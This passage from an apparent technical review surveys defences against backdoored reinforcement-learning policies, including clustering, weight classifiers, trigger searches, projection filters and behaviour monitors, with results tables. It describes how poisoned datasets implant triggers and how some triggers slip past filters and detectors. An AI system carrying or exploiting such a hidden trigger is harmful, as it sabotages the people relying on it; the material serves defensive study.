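Unlike a picture of a stop sign, which has a correct label, a state in a game doesn't come with a correct action. The defender can group states by the action the policy took, but the lack of correct actions makes later retraining difficult. Kiourti and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning would have to return to the environment, which may itself be poisoned, while supervised training needs correct actions, and the only available source of actions is the backdoored policy. This objection is weaker if the policy learned from a fixed dataset, because the defender can delete the suspicious samples and retrain on the rest.

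Clustering also assumes that a policy has only one reason for taking a given action in clean states. A policy may move the paddle left because the ball is on the left, or because the ball is about to bounce that way. When Kiourti and colleagues clustered a sample of Breakout states, 10% of which were poisoned, k-means with two clusters separated two kinds of clean state and grouped the poisoned states with one of them. With three clusters, the poisoned states got their own cluster. But Kiourti and colleagues knew which states were poisoned. A defender would not, and so would not know that three was the right number of clusters.

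Uneven use of actions can make the method flag the wrong cluster. For example, a driving dataset might contain 90,000 clean steps and 10,000 poisoned steps that all show hard braking. If the car brakes hard in 2% of the clean steps, the group for this action contains 1,800 clean and 10,000 poisoned steps. The clean steps then form the smaller cluster, which is the one the method flags. Continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, have no natural groups.

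The order of the data also makes detection harder. Successive states resemble each other, so clusters may simply correspond to phases of a game. A trigger can also extend over several steps, so that no single sample contains it. *Don't Watch Me* (2022), which describes a backdoor for self-driving cars with a trigger in space and time, gives this as the fundamental reason both methods failed in its tests. Each poisoned sample corresponds to one malicious output in a classifier, but not necessarily in a policy. The test data consisted of 24,000 samples from a highway simulator, 494 of them poisoned, divided into five sets by action.

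### Tests on poisoned training data

Activation clustering also failed on the original TrojDRL backdoor. Kiourti and colleagues attributed this mainly to having too few poisoned states to form a cluster. They discussed spectral signatures but did not test them.

*Stop-and-Go* (2020) tested both methods on a policy that controls a car to reduce traffic jams, using 80,000 genuine samples and 800 with the trigger. Its spectral test handled acceleration and deceleration separately, but the triggered samples' scores still fell within the range of the genuine ones. Clustering did no better, with a silhouette score of 0.74 for the genuine data and 0.75 for the poisoned data.

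The most extensive test concerns offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed dataset of recorded states, actions and rewards without interacting with the environment. Such datasets are often public, so an attacker can poison one and wait for others to download it. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) first trained an agent to earn as little reward as possible. They then added a trigger to 10% of the observations, replaced the actions recorded with them with the bad agent's actions, and assigned those actions high rewards. All nine training algorithms tested learned the backdoor to some extent. Showing the trigger for 20 steps cut the average return by 47% to 65% in the four tasks, while performance without the trigger fell by 3.4%.

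For activation clustering, Gong and colleagues compressed the activations to three dimensions, split them into two clusters and flagged any cluster with less than 35% of the samples. In the table, precision is the share of flagged samples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned samples that the method flagged. F1 is 2 · precision · recall/(precision + recall). All values are averages over the nine algorithms.

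| Task | Clustering: precision | Clustering: recall | Clustering: F1 | Spectral signatures: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 10.4% | 17.3% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Half-Cheetah (running robot) | 5.1% | 12.5% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 18.7% | 35.9% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Carla-Lane (driving from images) | 39.4% | 49.5% | 0.42 | about 0.26 |

If a tenth of the tested samples were poisoned, as in the dataset, flagging samples at random would give a precision of 10%. By that standard, clustering was no better than chance on Hopper and worse than chance on Half-Cheetah. Spectral signatures did poorly even though Gong and colleagues had the method remove 1.2 times the true number of poisoned samples, a number that a real defender would not know.

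However, the averages for the driving task combine very different results. Clustering found the poisoned samples almost perfectly with three of the nine training algorithms (F1 between 0.92 and 1.0) and found none with three others. Gong and colleagues suggest that the driving trigger, a white patch, is easier to find because it differs so much from the pixels around it. But the patch was the same for all nine algorithms, so the algorithm matters too. A defender who has the dataset might do better by training on it with several algorithms and comparing the flagged samples, although nobody seems to have tested this.

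### Classifiers trained on labelled policies

In most rounds of the TrojAI programme, teams received a set of trained models, labelled as backdoored or clean, and used them to build a detector. A server then ran the detector on models the team had not seen. The programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the detector assigned to the correct label. Lower is better, and a detector that always outputs 50% scores log 2 ≈ 0.69. The programme later switched to AUC, which depends only on how well the detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones.

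Reese and colleagues analysed three of the reinforcement learning rounds in detail:

| Round | Models analysed | Detectors | Teams | Mean cross-entropy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld (August 2023) | 296 | 19 | 5 | 0.300 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory (September 2024) | 48 | 17 | 5 | 0.391 | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium (October 2024) | 80 | 8 | 4 | 0.294 | 0.950 |

These averages include only detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.5, an AUC of at least 0.85, and results for more than half of the models, so they reflect how well good detectors did rather than typical submissions. The detectors are also not independent attempts, since 11 of the 19 in the Randomized LavaWorld round came from two teams, which both averaged 0.999. Still, several quite different methods identified backdoored policies in these rounds almost without error, including policies with in-distribution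 triggers.

One successful approach examines only a policy's weights, without running the policy. For each layer, the detector computes simple statistics, such as the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and largest singular values, and passes them to a classifier made of decision trees. Processing all the models in the Randomized LavaWorld round took about 17 minutes.

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, use the individual weights instead. They divide the weights of each layer by their standard deviation, so that the overall scale doesn't matter. Then they test how well each weight separates clean from backdoored models by itself, and keep the 1,000 best. Finally they fit a logistic regression,

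P(backdoored) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

where x contains the selected weights of a model, and the classifier learns w and b from the labelled models.

Huster and colleagues tested whether backdoored image classifiers have larger weights, which might be needed to react strongly to a small trigger. They found that the average size of the weights was distributed almost identically in clean and backdoored models. However, a classifier that used the weight sizes of all layers together identified 64% of unseen models correctly, so the weights do carry information about the backdoor, but finding the pattern required labelled examples.

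The arbitrary order of neurons is a problem here, as it is when comparing two networks directly. Huster and colleagues address it by sorting each layer's weights by value, so (0.3, −0.1, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.3, 0.7). Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten-digit classifiers trained from random weights. The LavaWorld policies also started from random weights, but sorting didn't help there, possibly because some weights, such as those of the three action outputs, have a fixed position in every network.

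A third approach comes from Manoj Acharya and colleagues (2023), who look at how sensitive the policy is to its input. Before a policy turns its outputs into probabilities, it computes a score z_a for each action a. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives

J_{a,i} = ∂z_a/∂x_i

which shows how much the score of action a changes when input number i changes slightly. Acharya and colleagues compute these derivatives for many clean states, and do the same for the critic's estimate of future reward. In LavaWorld, with 147 inputs, three actions and one reward estimate, this gives 4 × 147 = 588 numbers per state. They add the entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how undecided the policy is, and train a neural network on the labelled policies. The design of the network ensures that the order of the states makes no difference.

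The method relies on the fact that a backdoored policy has learned to value states that a clean one avoids. In an example from Reese and colleagues, lava in front of the agent counts against moving forward in the clean policy but not in the backdoored one. This difference is visible without the trigger. This is consistent with the limit on what clean rollouts can reveal, because derivatives describe how the policy would react to inputs outside the rollout.

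The table compares the AUC of these methods in the two LavaWorld rounds.

| Method | LavaWorld | Randomized LavaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics and decision trees | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Linear classifier, unsorted weights | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Linear classifier, sorted weights | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Jacobians (Acharya and colleagues) | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The Jacobian result for Randomized LavaWorld is the most impressive, because the detector wasn't tuned for that environment. The unsorted linear classifier had an AUC of 0.89 there, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than predicting 50% every time. It ranked the policies fairly well but was sometimes very confident and wrong. A defender judging a single policy needs a reliable probability or threshold, which a good ranking doesn't provide.

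### Why the labelled models matter

Huster and colleagues had 238 labelled policies for the LavaWorld round and 222 for the randomized version. Most defenders won't have a comparable set and would have to train the policies themselves, for the same task and with the same kind of network, and guess which attacks to include. This takes a lot of compute even in a small grid world. If half of the 222 policies were backdoored, producing that half would take about 850 training runs at the 13% success rate that Ashcraft and colleagues report for Randomized LavaWorld.

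The number of example policies matters because a detector has far more features than examples. With thousands of weights and only ten policies, some weights will separate the clean policies from the backdoored ones by chance. Reese and colleagues found signs of this overfitting in several teams' submissions, which did well on the training models and worse on hidden ones. The number of examples needed depends on the task. On small image classifiers trained for a controlled experiment, 20 labelled models were enough for an AUC above 0.95.

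Training a detector on many models also doesn't help if they differ from the suspect policy. The training and test policies in a TrojAI round came from the same process, with the same tasks and similar triggers. If an attacker uses another training algorithm or another kind of backdoor, the detector may have learned the wrong pattern. The Jacobian method's good transfer is encouraging, but it was between two versions of the same grid world.

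The networks in these rounds were also small. Reese and colleagues say weight analysis works best on small models because a backdoor can more easily be spread over many tiny changes in a large network. In their experiments on image classifiers, detection accuracy fell as the models grew. The Safety Gymnasium round only partly fits this pattern. Detectors classified 95% of the shallower networks correctly and 84% of the deeper ones, but they did better on wide networks than on narrow ones.

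Most detectors misclassified some of the policies. In the Colorful Memory round, only 5 of the 17 detectors correctly classified a policy with a particular nine-square trigger. The error rates are also uncertain because there were so few policies. If 24 of the 48 policies were clean, a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have an actual false positive rate of up to 12%, at 95% confidence.

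### Searching for the trigger

A defender without labelled policies or training data can try to find the trigger itself. Neural Cleanse, another method for image classifiers, does this one label at a time. For each target label y, it looks for a mask m and a pattern Δ that change the classification of any clean image x to y while altering as few pixels as possible:

minimise Σₓ loss(f((1 − m)∘x + m∘Δ), y) + λ · |m|

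Here f is the network, |m| is the size of the mask, and λ is the weight given to that size. Changing enough of an image can make the network output any label, but a backdoor makes a smaller change sufficient for the attacker's chosen label. If one label needs a much smaller mask than the others, the defender suspects a backdoor and has a candidate for the trigger.

Neural Cleanse can be applied to policies by treating actions as labels. When Kiourti and colleagues tested it on their targeted backdoor in Breakout, Neural Cleanse recovered a patch close to the real trigger in the top left corner. It failed on the untargeted backdoor, which makes the policy act randomly. That trigger does not force any single action, and the search returned a different pattern for each of the four actions. The BAFFLE backdoors are also untargeted, and Neural Cleanse identified only 2 of 36 poisoned agents.

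Neural Cleanse also looks for a fixed pattern in a single observation, and so cannot find a trigger made of an opponent's movements. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, search for such triggers by looking for low reward instead of a particular action. They freeze the suspect policy and train an opponent against it in two phases:

- In the performing phase, the opponent acts for N steps. At each step it receives the suspect's reward with the sign reversed, so it learns movements that make the suspect do badly.
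- In the observing phase, the opponent stops acting for 50 steps. If the suspect's total reward over these steps is unusually low, or if a humanoid robot falls over, the opponent gets a large bonus. Otherwise it gets a penalty.

The pause gives a triggered policy time to fail. Guo and colleagues found that its reward became clearly lower than normal only after about 40 steps, and then stayed low even if the opponent stood still or moved at random. Waiting probably also helps exclude opponents that win by ordinary means, such as blocking the way, since their advantage should shrink when they stop. Whether the training finds a trigger depends on the starting positions, so they repeat it with many random seeds and count how often it succeeds. They report that this distinguished all backdoored agents from clean ones in their experiments.

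*Plan2Cleanse* replaces the trained opponent with a tree search like those in game-playing programs. The nodes of the tree are states of the simulator, and the branches are possible actions of the opponent. In each round, the search follows a path to the end of the tree and tries a new action there. Sometimes it picks the action at random from the whole range. Otherwise it picks one from the region closest to the most damaging action found so far. The simulator then plays out the suspect policy's response, and the search updates the value of each action a in state s on the path:

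Q(s, a) ← −R + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the suspect's reward, and s′ is the next state. The search takes the maximum because an average could hide rare triggers. If one of ten continuations lowers the suspect's reward by 10 points and the others don't lower it at all, the average damage is 1 but the maximum is 10, so the search continues along this branch. At the end, the defender replays the most damaging sequences to confirm that they work reliably.

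The main experiments compared this search with PolicyCleanse and random actions, using races between simulated robots and a policy that manages a mobile phone network. The backdoors in the phone network policy had three levels of responsiveness, meaning how readily the trigger sets them off. The table shows the share of random seeds in which each method found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes.

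| Setting | Random actions | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robots ("Ant") | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid robots | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Phone network, high responsiveness | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, moderate responsiveness | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, minimal responsiveness | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse was much better at finding the less responsive backdoors and found no valid trigger in any clean policy. For the four-legged robots, random actions did as well as PolicyCleanse, so that backdoor was easy to set off by accident. The gap between the methods is also smaller than the table shows if a defender can repeat the search with many seeds. If each seed had an independent 12.1% chance of success, 20 seeds would find a trigger 92% of the time. But repeating the search doesn't help if it can never reach a particular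 policy's trigger, and no tree search is guaranteed to find a rare trigger.

BIRD and SHINE also reconstruct triggers, but mainly to repair the policy afterwards. BIRD removes neurons that respond to the backdoor, then fine-tunes the network on clean data while constraining its activations. SHINE reconstructs a patch in the observation and retrains the policy to ignore it. Plan2Cleanse reports a failed attempt to reproduce SHINE's published performance on Atari games, despite using the official code and advice from SHINE's first author. SHINE's effectiveness on these games remains doubtful until someone reproduces its results.

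### What a found trigger adds

A classifier that works on weights or activations gives a probability that a policy is backdoored. If the defender finds a trigger, they can test its effect directly by running the policy many times from the same starting states, with and without the trigger. A drop from 90 wins in 100 games without the trigger to 10 in 100 with it would show that something is wrong, even to someone who doesn't trust the detector.

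If a clean policy is available, repeating the experiment on it helps to find the cause. Input sequences that defeat both policies probably exploit an ordinary weakness of the task or the training method. A backdoor is more likely if the sequences defeat only the suspect policy, although an accidental weakness from one training run would look the same.

Finding a trigger also makes activations easier to study. The defender can record them in triggered and untriggered runs and see which neurons change, instead of searching unlabelled data for clusters that may not exist. The defender can then use these recordings to test a monitor before deployment. The trigger doesn't have to match the attacker's exactly, as long as it sets off the same behaviour.

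Reese and colleagues suggest using a weight classifier for a quick first check, then a trigger search to confirm what it flags. The search takes much longer and can find only the kinds of harm the defender specifies. For example, a search for lost reward may miss a delivery robot that still arrives on time but takes a route past the attacker's camera. Plan2Cleanse lets the defender replace the reward with another measure of harm, such as falls or lost connections, but the defender has to think of that harm in advance.

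## Filtering triggers out by projecting states onto a clean subspace

A defender who still doubts a policy after screening but can't afford to replace it could use it anyway if they could keep triggers from reaching it. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a filter that removes from each observation whatever doesn't vary in normal operation. The filter doesn't read or change the policy's weights, so black-box access is enough. The defender also needs a place to run the policy where no trigger can appear, such as an enclosed track for a self-driving car.

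The method works as follows:

1. Run the policy for n clean episodes and take one state from each, so that the samples are independent. Each state sⱼ is a list of D numbers.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σₙ = (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼsⱼᵀ, a D×D table of how these numbers vary together. If the average state isn't zero, subtract it first and add it back at the end.
3. Find the eigenvectors u₁, …, u_D of this matrix and their eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_D. The eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the clean states along its direction.
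4. Keep the d directions with the largest eigenvalues. Together they span the "safe subspace" E.
5. During use, replace each observed state s with its projection Proj_E(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ(uᵢ · s), where i runs from 1 to d, and give the policy this projection instead.

### A three-dimensional example

Suppose a wheeled robot on a flat floor observes its position as three numbers (east, north and height), measured from the centre of the room. Four clean samples are (2, 0, 0), (−2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). Their covariance matrix has 2, 0.5 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the eigenvectors are the three axes. The defender keeps the first two, so the projection sets the height to zero. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds a trigger to the reading (1, 0.5, 0).

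| Trigger | Observed state | After projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 3) | (1, 0.5, 3) | (1, 0.5, 0) | Trigger gone |
| (−2, 0, 0) | (−1, 0.5, 0) | (−1, 0.5, 0) | Trigger unchanged |
| (3, 0, 4) | (4, 0.5, 4) | (4, 0.5, 0) | Part of the trigger remains |

A trigger can pass through the projection even if it looks abnormal. A reading of (1000, 0, 0) would also pass unchanged, even though the robot has never left the room, because the projection filters changes by their direction, not their size.

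### The guarantee and its assumptions

Bharti and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the filtered policy can lose. Let V* be the value of the best policy without triggers, meaning its expected total reward when a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much. Let V be the value of the filtered policy while the attacker is using triggers. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V* − V ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

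provided that the number of clean samples is at least

n ≥ C · dB²L²K⁴‖Σ‖² / (δ\*²(1 − γ)⁴ε²) · (D + log(2/δ))

The paper's abstract shortens this to O(D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²)). The symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D, d | Numbers in a state; directions kept |
| γ | Discount factor |
| ε | Allowed loss from estimating the subspace with limited data |
| δ | Probability that the guarantee fails |
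| L | Limit on how quickly the action probabilities change with the state |
| B | Limit on the average length of the observed states, triggers included |
| K | Measure of how often clean states take extreme values |
| ‖Σ‖ | Largest eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix |
| δ\* | Gap λ_d − λ_{d+1} between the last direction kept and the first one discarded |
| C | A fixed constant |

The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the backdoored policy is optimal when no trigger is present. It also assumes that clean states have a bounded length along the discarded directions and that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution. The policy must be smooth, meaning that ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖₁ ≤ L‖s − s′‖₂ for any two states. The trigger must lie entirely in the discarded directions, but the attacker may choose a different trigger at each step based on everything that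 has happened so far.

The proof splits the loss into three parts. The first is the information about clean states that the projection discards, which gives the square-root term. The second is the effect of the trigger f, which is zero because Proj_E(s + f) = Proj_E(s). The third comes from using an estimated subspace instead of the true one and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The bound shows what makes the problem harder, but it is far too loose for planning how much data to collect. With γ = 0.99, no policy's return can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. For an estimation error of ε = 1 on Breakout, where D is 28,224, the short formula gives about 2.8 trillion samples, even before counting the other factors. In the experiments, tens of thousands were enough. The square-root term has a multiplier of 10,000 when L = 1, so the discarded variance must total less than 0.0001 for the bound to rule anything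 out.

The smoothness requirement also excludes some policies. A policy that always takes the highest-scoring action switches abruptly at the boundary between two actions, so it fails the requirement unless it takes the same action in every state. A policy that samples its actions from gradually changing probabilities can meet it.

### Results on two Atari games

Bharti and colleagues tested the filter on Boxing and Breakout, using backdoors trained by poisoning the environment. In Boxing, the policy observes 32 bytes of the game's memory. The trigger changes one unused byte, normally always 0, to 255. The triggered player then walks up to the opponent and takes the punches without fighting back. This case is ideal for the filter because the clean states have no variance in the trigger's direction.

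In Breakout, the policy observes the last four 84×84-pixel screens. The trigger is a 6×6-pixel white square near the top left, which makes the paddle stop moving. In both games, the filtered policy regained its clean performance under attack once the filter was built from enough samples. Bharti and colleagues tried 1 to 24 samples for Boxing and 2,048 to 36,864 for Breakout, and averaged results over four trials of five episodes each. Breakout needs many samples because n samples can span at most n directions, so a filter built from 2,048 samples discards most of the policy's normal input.

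If d is too small, the filter removes information the policy needs, and if it is too large, the trigger gets through. Bharti and colleagues kept every direction with an eigenvalue of at least 10⁻¹⁰. The eigenvalues dropped sharply after 24 directions in Boxing and near 20,000 in Breakout, and the filter worked best with d near these values.

### The missing tile

Vyas and colleagues repeated the Breakout experiment with their missing-tile trigger. The filter again removed a white square from the corner, and the policy's score rose above its clean level. But the missing tile stayed visible after the projection, and the score under attack did not improve at any sample size. With 32,768 samples, changing the number of directions didn't help much either. The score rose slightly when they used more than 25,000 directions, with no clear sign of further gains up to 28,000, the largest number they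 tried.

This is probably because tiles also disappear in normal play. If two clean screens differ only in one tile, the difference between them is this kind of trigger, so a subspace that contains both screens also contains the trigger. Keeping far fewer directions might blur the missing tile, but it would also blur the real gaps in the wall.

Vyas and colleagues argue that the guarantees "may not hold against all realistic triggers as claimed". However, the missing tile is not a counterexample to the theorem, because it violates the assumption that the trigger lies in the discarded directions. Bharti and colleagues themselves list this assumption as a limitation. Without it, the second part of the loss is no longer zero. The same reasoning then allows an extra loss of up to

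L · m/(1 − γ)²

where m is the greatest length of the part of the trigger inside E. This term doesn't contain n, so even unlimited clean data wouldn't reduce it.

The experiment shows that an attacker can break the assumption with a simple change to the picture, though one trigger in one game doesn't show that every in-distribution trigger gets past the filter. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check the assumption, and so can't tell whether the guarantee applies. Vyas and colleagues concluded that a defender should look at the policy's neuron activations instead.

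### Triggers that lie partly inside the subspace

Even a trigger that doesn't resemble part of the game can overlap with the subspace. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) tested the filter on Q\*bert, another Atari game. A large trace of the trigger remained in the top left corner after projection. The filter still reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 18% while keeping the score high. Against an attacker who had planned for the filter, no filter setting gave both a low attack success rate and a high score.

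Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, measured how the overlap affects the result. Their policies control a mobile phone network using 160 inputs, which are eight measurements of signal and connection quality over 20 time steps. The filter keeps 20 directions. For a trigger Δ, they compute

η = ‖Proj_⊥(Δ)‖ / ‖Δ‖

where Proj_⊥ keeps only the part outside the subspace. If η = 1, the filter removes the trigger completely. Otherwise a share √(1 − η²) of its length remains. The trigger (3, 0, 4) in the robot example has η = 0.8, yet 60% of its length gets through.

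Uddin and colleagues first constructed triggers with η = 1 by removing every part that lay inside the subspace. The filter restored full performance against all four attack methods, even with only eight clean samples. This test favours the filter, because the researchers built the triggers to satisfy the theorem's main assumption. They then tested the complete triggers, which imitate a worse connection by lowering the measured data rates and raising the error rates. The table shows how much of the lost reward each defence recovered.

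| Attack | η | Share of trigger length remaining | Recovery with projection | Recovery with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0.0% | 100% |

Uddin and colleagues call η the sole predictor of recovery. That is a strong claim to base on four attacks on one dataset, though the order of the results is consistent with it.

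An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Here it was trained only on clean data. Bharti and colleagues describe their projection as a special case of an autoencoder. A general autoencoder can also learn curved patterns, so it can correct a combination of readings that never occurs in clean data, even if each reading is normal by itself. It might not correct a missing tile, because that looks much like an ordinary game situation, and Uddin and colleagues tested only on network data.

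The length of the part that the filter removes can also be used to detect triggers. This detector had an AUC of 0.98 to 1.00 for triggers with η = 1, but only 0.52 to 0.62, little better than chance, for the three complete triggers that defeated the projection. Some triggered inputs lay closer to the subspace than clean ones. A small neural network reached an AUC of 1.00 on the same triggers, but it was trained on labelled triggered examples, which a defender normally doesn't have.

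The samples used to estimate the subspace must also be free of triggers. When 10% of those samples contained the complete BadRL trigger, recovery fell from 99.9% to zero, because the subspace then included the trigger's direction and the filter no longer removed it.

### Lost performance and running time

*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared the projection with several other defences, including its own, which monitors the policy's action probabilities. The table shows the average score over 1,000 episodes.

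| Game | No attack, no filter | No attack, filter | Attack, no filter | Attack, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 212.2 | 33.1 | 220.7 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 281.8 | 114.1 | 428.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 901.5 | 141.2 | 825.1 |

This failure differs from the one with the missing tile. In Breakout, the filtered policy scored about the same with and without the attack, so the filter seems to have stopped the trigger. But it also cut the policy's normal score by about half. The filter would therefore raise the average score in Breakout only if the trigger were present in more than about 55% of episodes. That standard may be too strict for a car, where a single triggered crash matters more than slightly worse driving every day.

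Too little data may explain part of the loss. In their timing test, Yu and colleagues built the filter from ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps each, or at most 20,000 states, many of them similar. If they did the same for the scores in the table, they used less data than Bharti and colleagues did in their more successful Breakout experiments.

In the timing test, building the filter took 0.93 hours. Running 1,000 episodes with it took 1.29 hours, more than five times as long as the 13.75 minutes they took without a defence. Vyas and colleagues report a running time of several days, longer than it took to train the agent.

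These times depend heavily on the size of the observations. For observations with D values, finding the eigenvectors takes on the order of D³ operations, and each projection takes about D². For Breakout, that is roughly 22 trillion operations once at the start and 800 million for every action. Uddin and colleagues use only 160 inputs and 20 directions, so each projection needs about 6,400 multiplications, which is fast enough for a controller that has to act within 10 milliseconds to a second.

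## Detecting triggered behaviour from states and actions

The projection filter changes every observation, so it can make a policy perform worse even when nobody is attacking. A monitor compares the policy's behaviour with a record of normal behaviour, without changing the observations. BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard, both from 2026, do this without reading activations. BehaviorGuard needs the policy's action probabilities at each step, while PolicyGuard needs only the states and the actions taken.

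### BehaviorGuard's drift score

During calibration, BehaviorGuard records action probabilities in clean runs and computes the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ for each action k. At step t of a later run, the policy gives action k the probability p_{t,k}. Yu and colleagues define the "behavioral drift score" as

BDSₜ = ½ Σₖ [(p_{t,k} − μₖ)/(σₖ + ε)]²

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a policy can move left, stay or move right:

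| | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean in clean runs | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation in clean runs | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary step | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Triggered step | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

In the ordinary step, each probability is half a standard deviation from its mean, so the score is ½(0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.375. In the triggered step, the probabilities are −2.4, −2.7 and 7.5 standard deviations from their means, so the score is ½(5.76 + 7.29 + 56.25) = 34.65.

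To judge a whole run, BehaviorGuard combines the mean score with a "tail statistic", the share of steps whose scores are rare. It estimates how common each score is by placing a small bell curve on every score in the run and adding the curves up. A score counts as rare if the resulting density is below the 5th percentile of the densities in the clean baseline. BehaviorGuard then converts the mean score and the tail statistic into z-values, which give their distance from the clean average in standard deviations, and computes

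(z_BDS + z_tail)/√2

The detector flags a run if its combined score exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs, which sets the false positive rate at about 5%. For example, if clean runs have a mean score of 1.4 ± 0.2 and a tail statistic of 5% ± 2%, a run with a mean score of 2.0 and a tail statistic of 12% has z-values of 3.0 and 3.5 and a combined score of 4.6.

The density comes from the run under test, so the tail statistic works best for brief triggers. If a trigger is active for most of a run, its scores are no longer rare, and detection depends on the mean.

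The drift score also doesn't use the state. Suppose a clean policy is always certain of its action and chooses each of the three actions a third of the time. Each probability then has a mean of 1/3 and a standard deviation of 0.47, and every step scores exactly 1.5. A trigger that makes this policy always go right also gives 1.5 at every step, so the score can't detect it. The method works better if the attacker's chosen action is normally rare, or if the policy is normally less certain.

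### The fallback action and its results

BehaviorGuard can also intervene during a run. It marks a step as abnormal if the step's drift score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores on clean steps. After five abnormal steps in a row, it replaces the policy's action with a fallback action half the time until the abnormal steps stop. If steps were independent, five clean steps in a row would all exceed the threshold with probability 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. False alarms are more common than that because successive steps resemble each other.

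The fallback action at step t is the one the policy took most often at that step in the clean runs. The table shows average scores over 1,000 episodes with the trigger when the policy is defended by BehaviorGuard, by SHINE, which reconstructs the trigger, or by STRIP, which blends observations with each other.

| Game | No attack | Attack, no defence | BehaviorGuard | SHINE | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
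| Breakout | 445.3 | 33.1 | 517.8 | 570.9 | 444.6 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 114.1 | 783.2 | 951.5 | 796.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 141.2 | 1,656.1 | – | – |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 |

BehaviorGuard restored all or nearly all of the score in all four games, with a detection AUC above 0.90 in each. When the trigger was a patch that moved around the corners of the screen over four steps, it recovered 98% of the lost reward, compared with 88% for SHINE.

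The Breakout result is surprisingly good, because the fallback depends only on the step number, and an action that suits the ball's position at step 300 of one game may be wrong at step 300 of another. Half of the actions during an alarm also still come from the triggered policy. Yet the attacked policy scored 72 points more than the same policy without an attack, a difference far too large to be due to chance over 1,000 episodes. Yu and colleagues attribute such gains to "regularization effects". Alternatively, the games may have unfolded in nearly the same way each time, so that the stored actions usually fitted. In that case the fallback would work much worse for a robot or a car.

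BehaviorGuard took 35 minutes, 19 for calibration and 16 to run 1,000 episodes. The projection filter took 2.2 hours, *SHINE* (2024) 6.75 hours, and *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) 1.3 hours. However, SHINE and BIRD spend most of their time on a one-off repair, after which the policy runs at its normal speed. BehaviorGuard adds about 2.5 minutes to every 1,000 episodes, so BIRD would take less time after roughly 25,000 episodes.

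Whether a repair works can depend on how the attacker inserted the backdoor. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, a Breakout policy with a TrojDRL backdoor scored 330 points under attack after repair with SHINE, but a policy whose weights the attacker had edited after training scored only 5 after the same repair. With BIRD, the scores were 275 and 17, respectively. Yu and colleagues did not test BehaviorGuard on such edited policies.

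### Does a dormant backdoor cause drift?

Yu and colleagues write that a backdoored policy must shift its action probabilities to make the backdoor reliable, and that this leaves detectable traces "even in the absence of triggers". This is a stronger claim than saying that triggers cause drift. If it is true, BehaviorGuard could screen policies before use. But in describing the method, they also write that the backdoored policy "remains indistinguishable from a clean model on benign inputs". If that were strictly true, there would be no drift to detect until the trigger appeared.

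The answer depends partly on which policy's clean runs set the baseline, which Yu and colleagues do not specify. The defender they describe has only the suspect policy and lacks the resources to train another, so the runs would have to come from that policy. The calibration time they report fits this, because it covers 1,000 episodes, which take about 14 minutes just to run, and leaves no time to train a clean Atari policy.

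If the baseline comes from the suspect policy's own runs, it will include any drift that a dormant backdoor causes. About 5% of the policy's later clean runs will exceed the threshold whether or not it has a backdoor, so BehaviorGuard can monitor the policy in use but can't tell from clean runs whether it has a backdoor. A baseline from a separate clean policy could reveal dormant drift, but it would also pick up ordinary differences between two training runs.

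It is unclear what BehaviorGuard's published Atari accuracy measures. Yu and colleagues introduce the figures as a test of whether the method identifies "trigger activations", but then interpret them as showing that it separates clean from backdoored policies. One of their two-player experiments compares 1,000 clean episodes with 1,000 triggered ones, so its AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 measures how well BehaviorGuard monitors for triggered behaviour.

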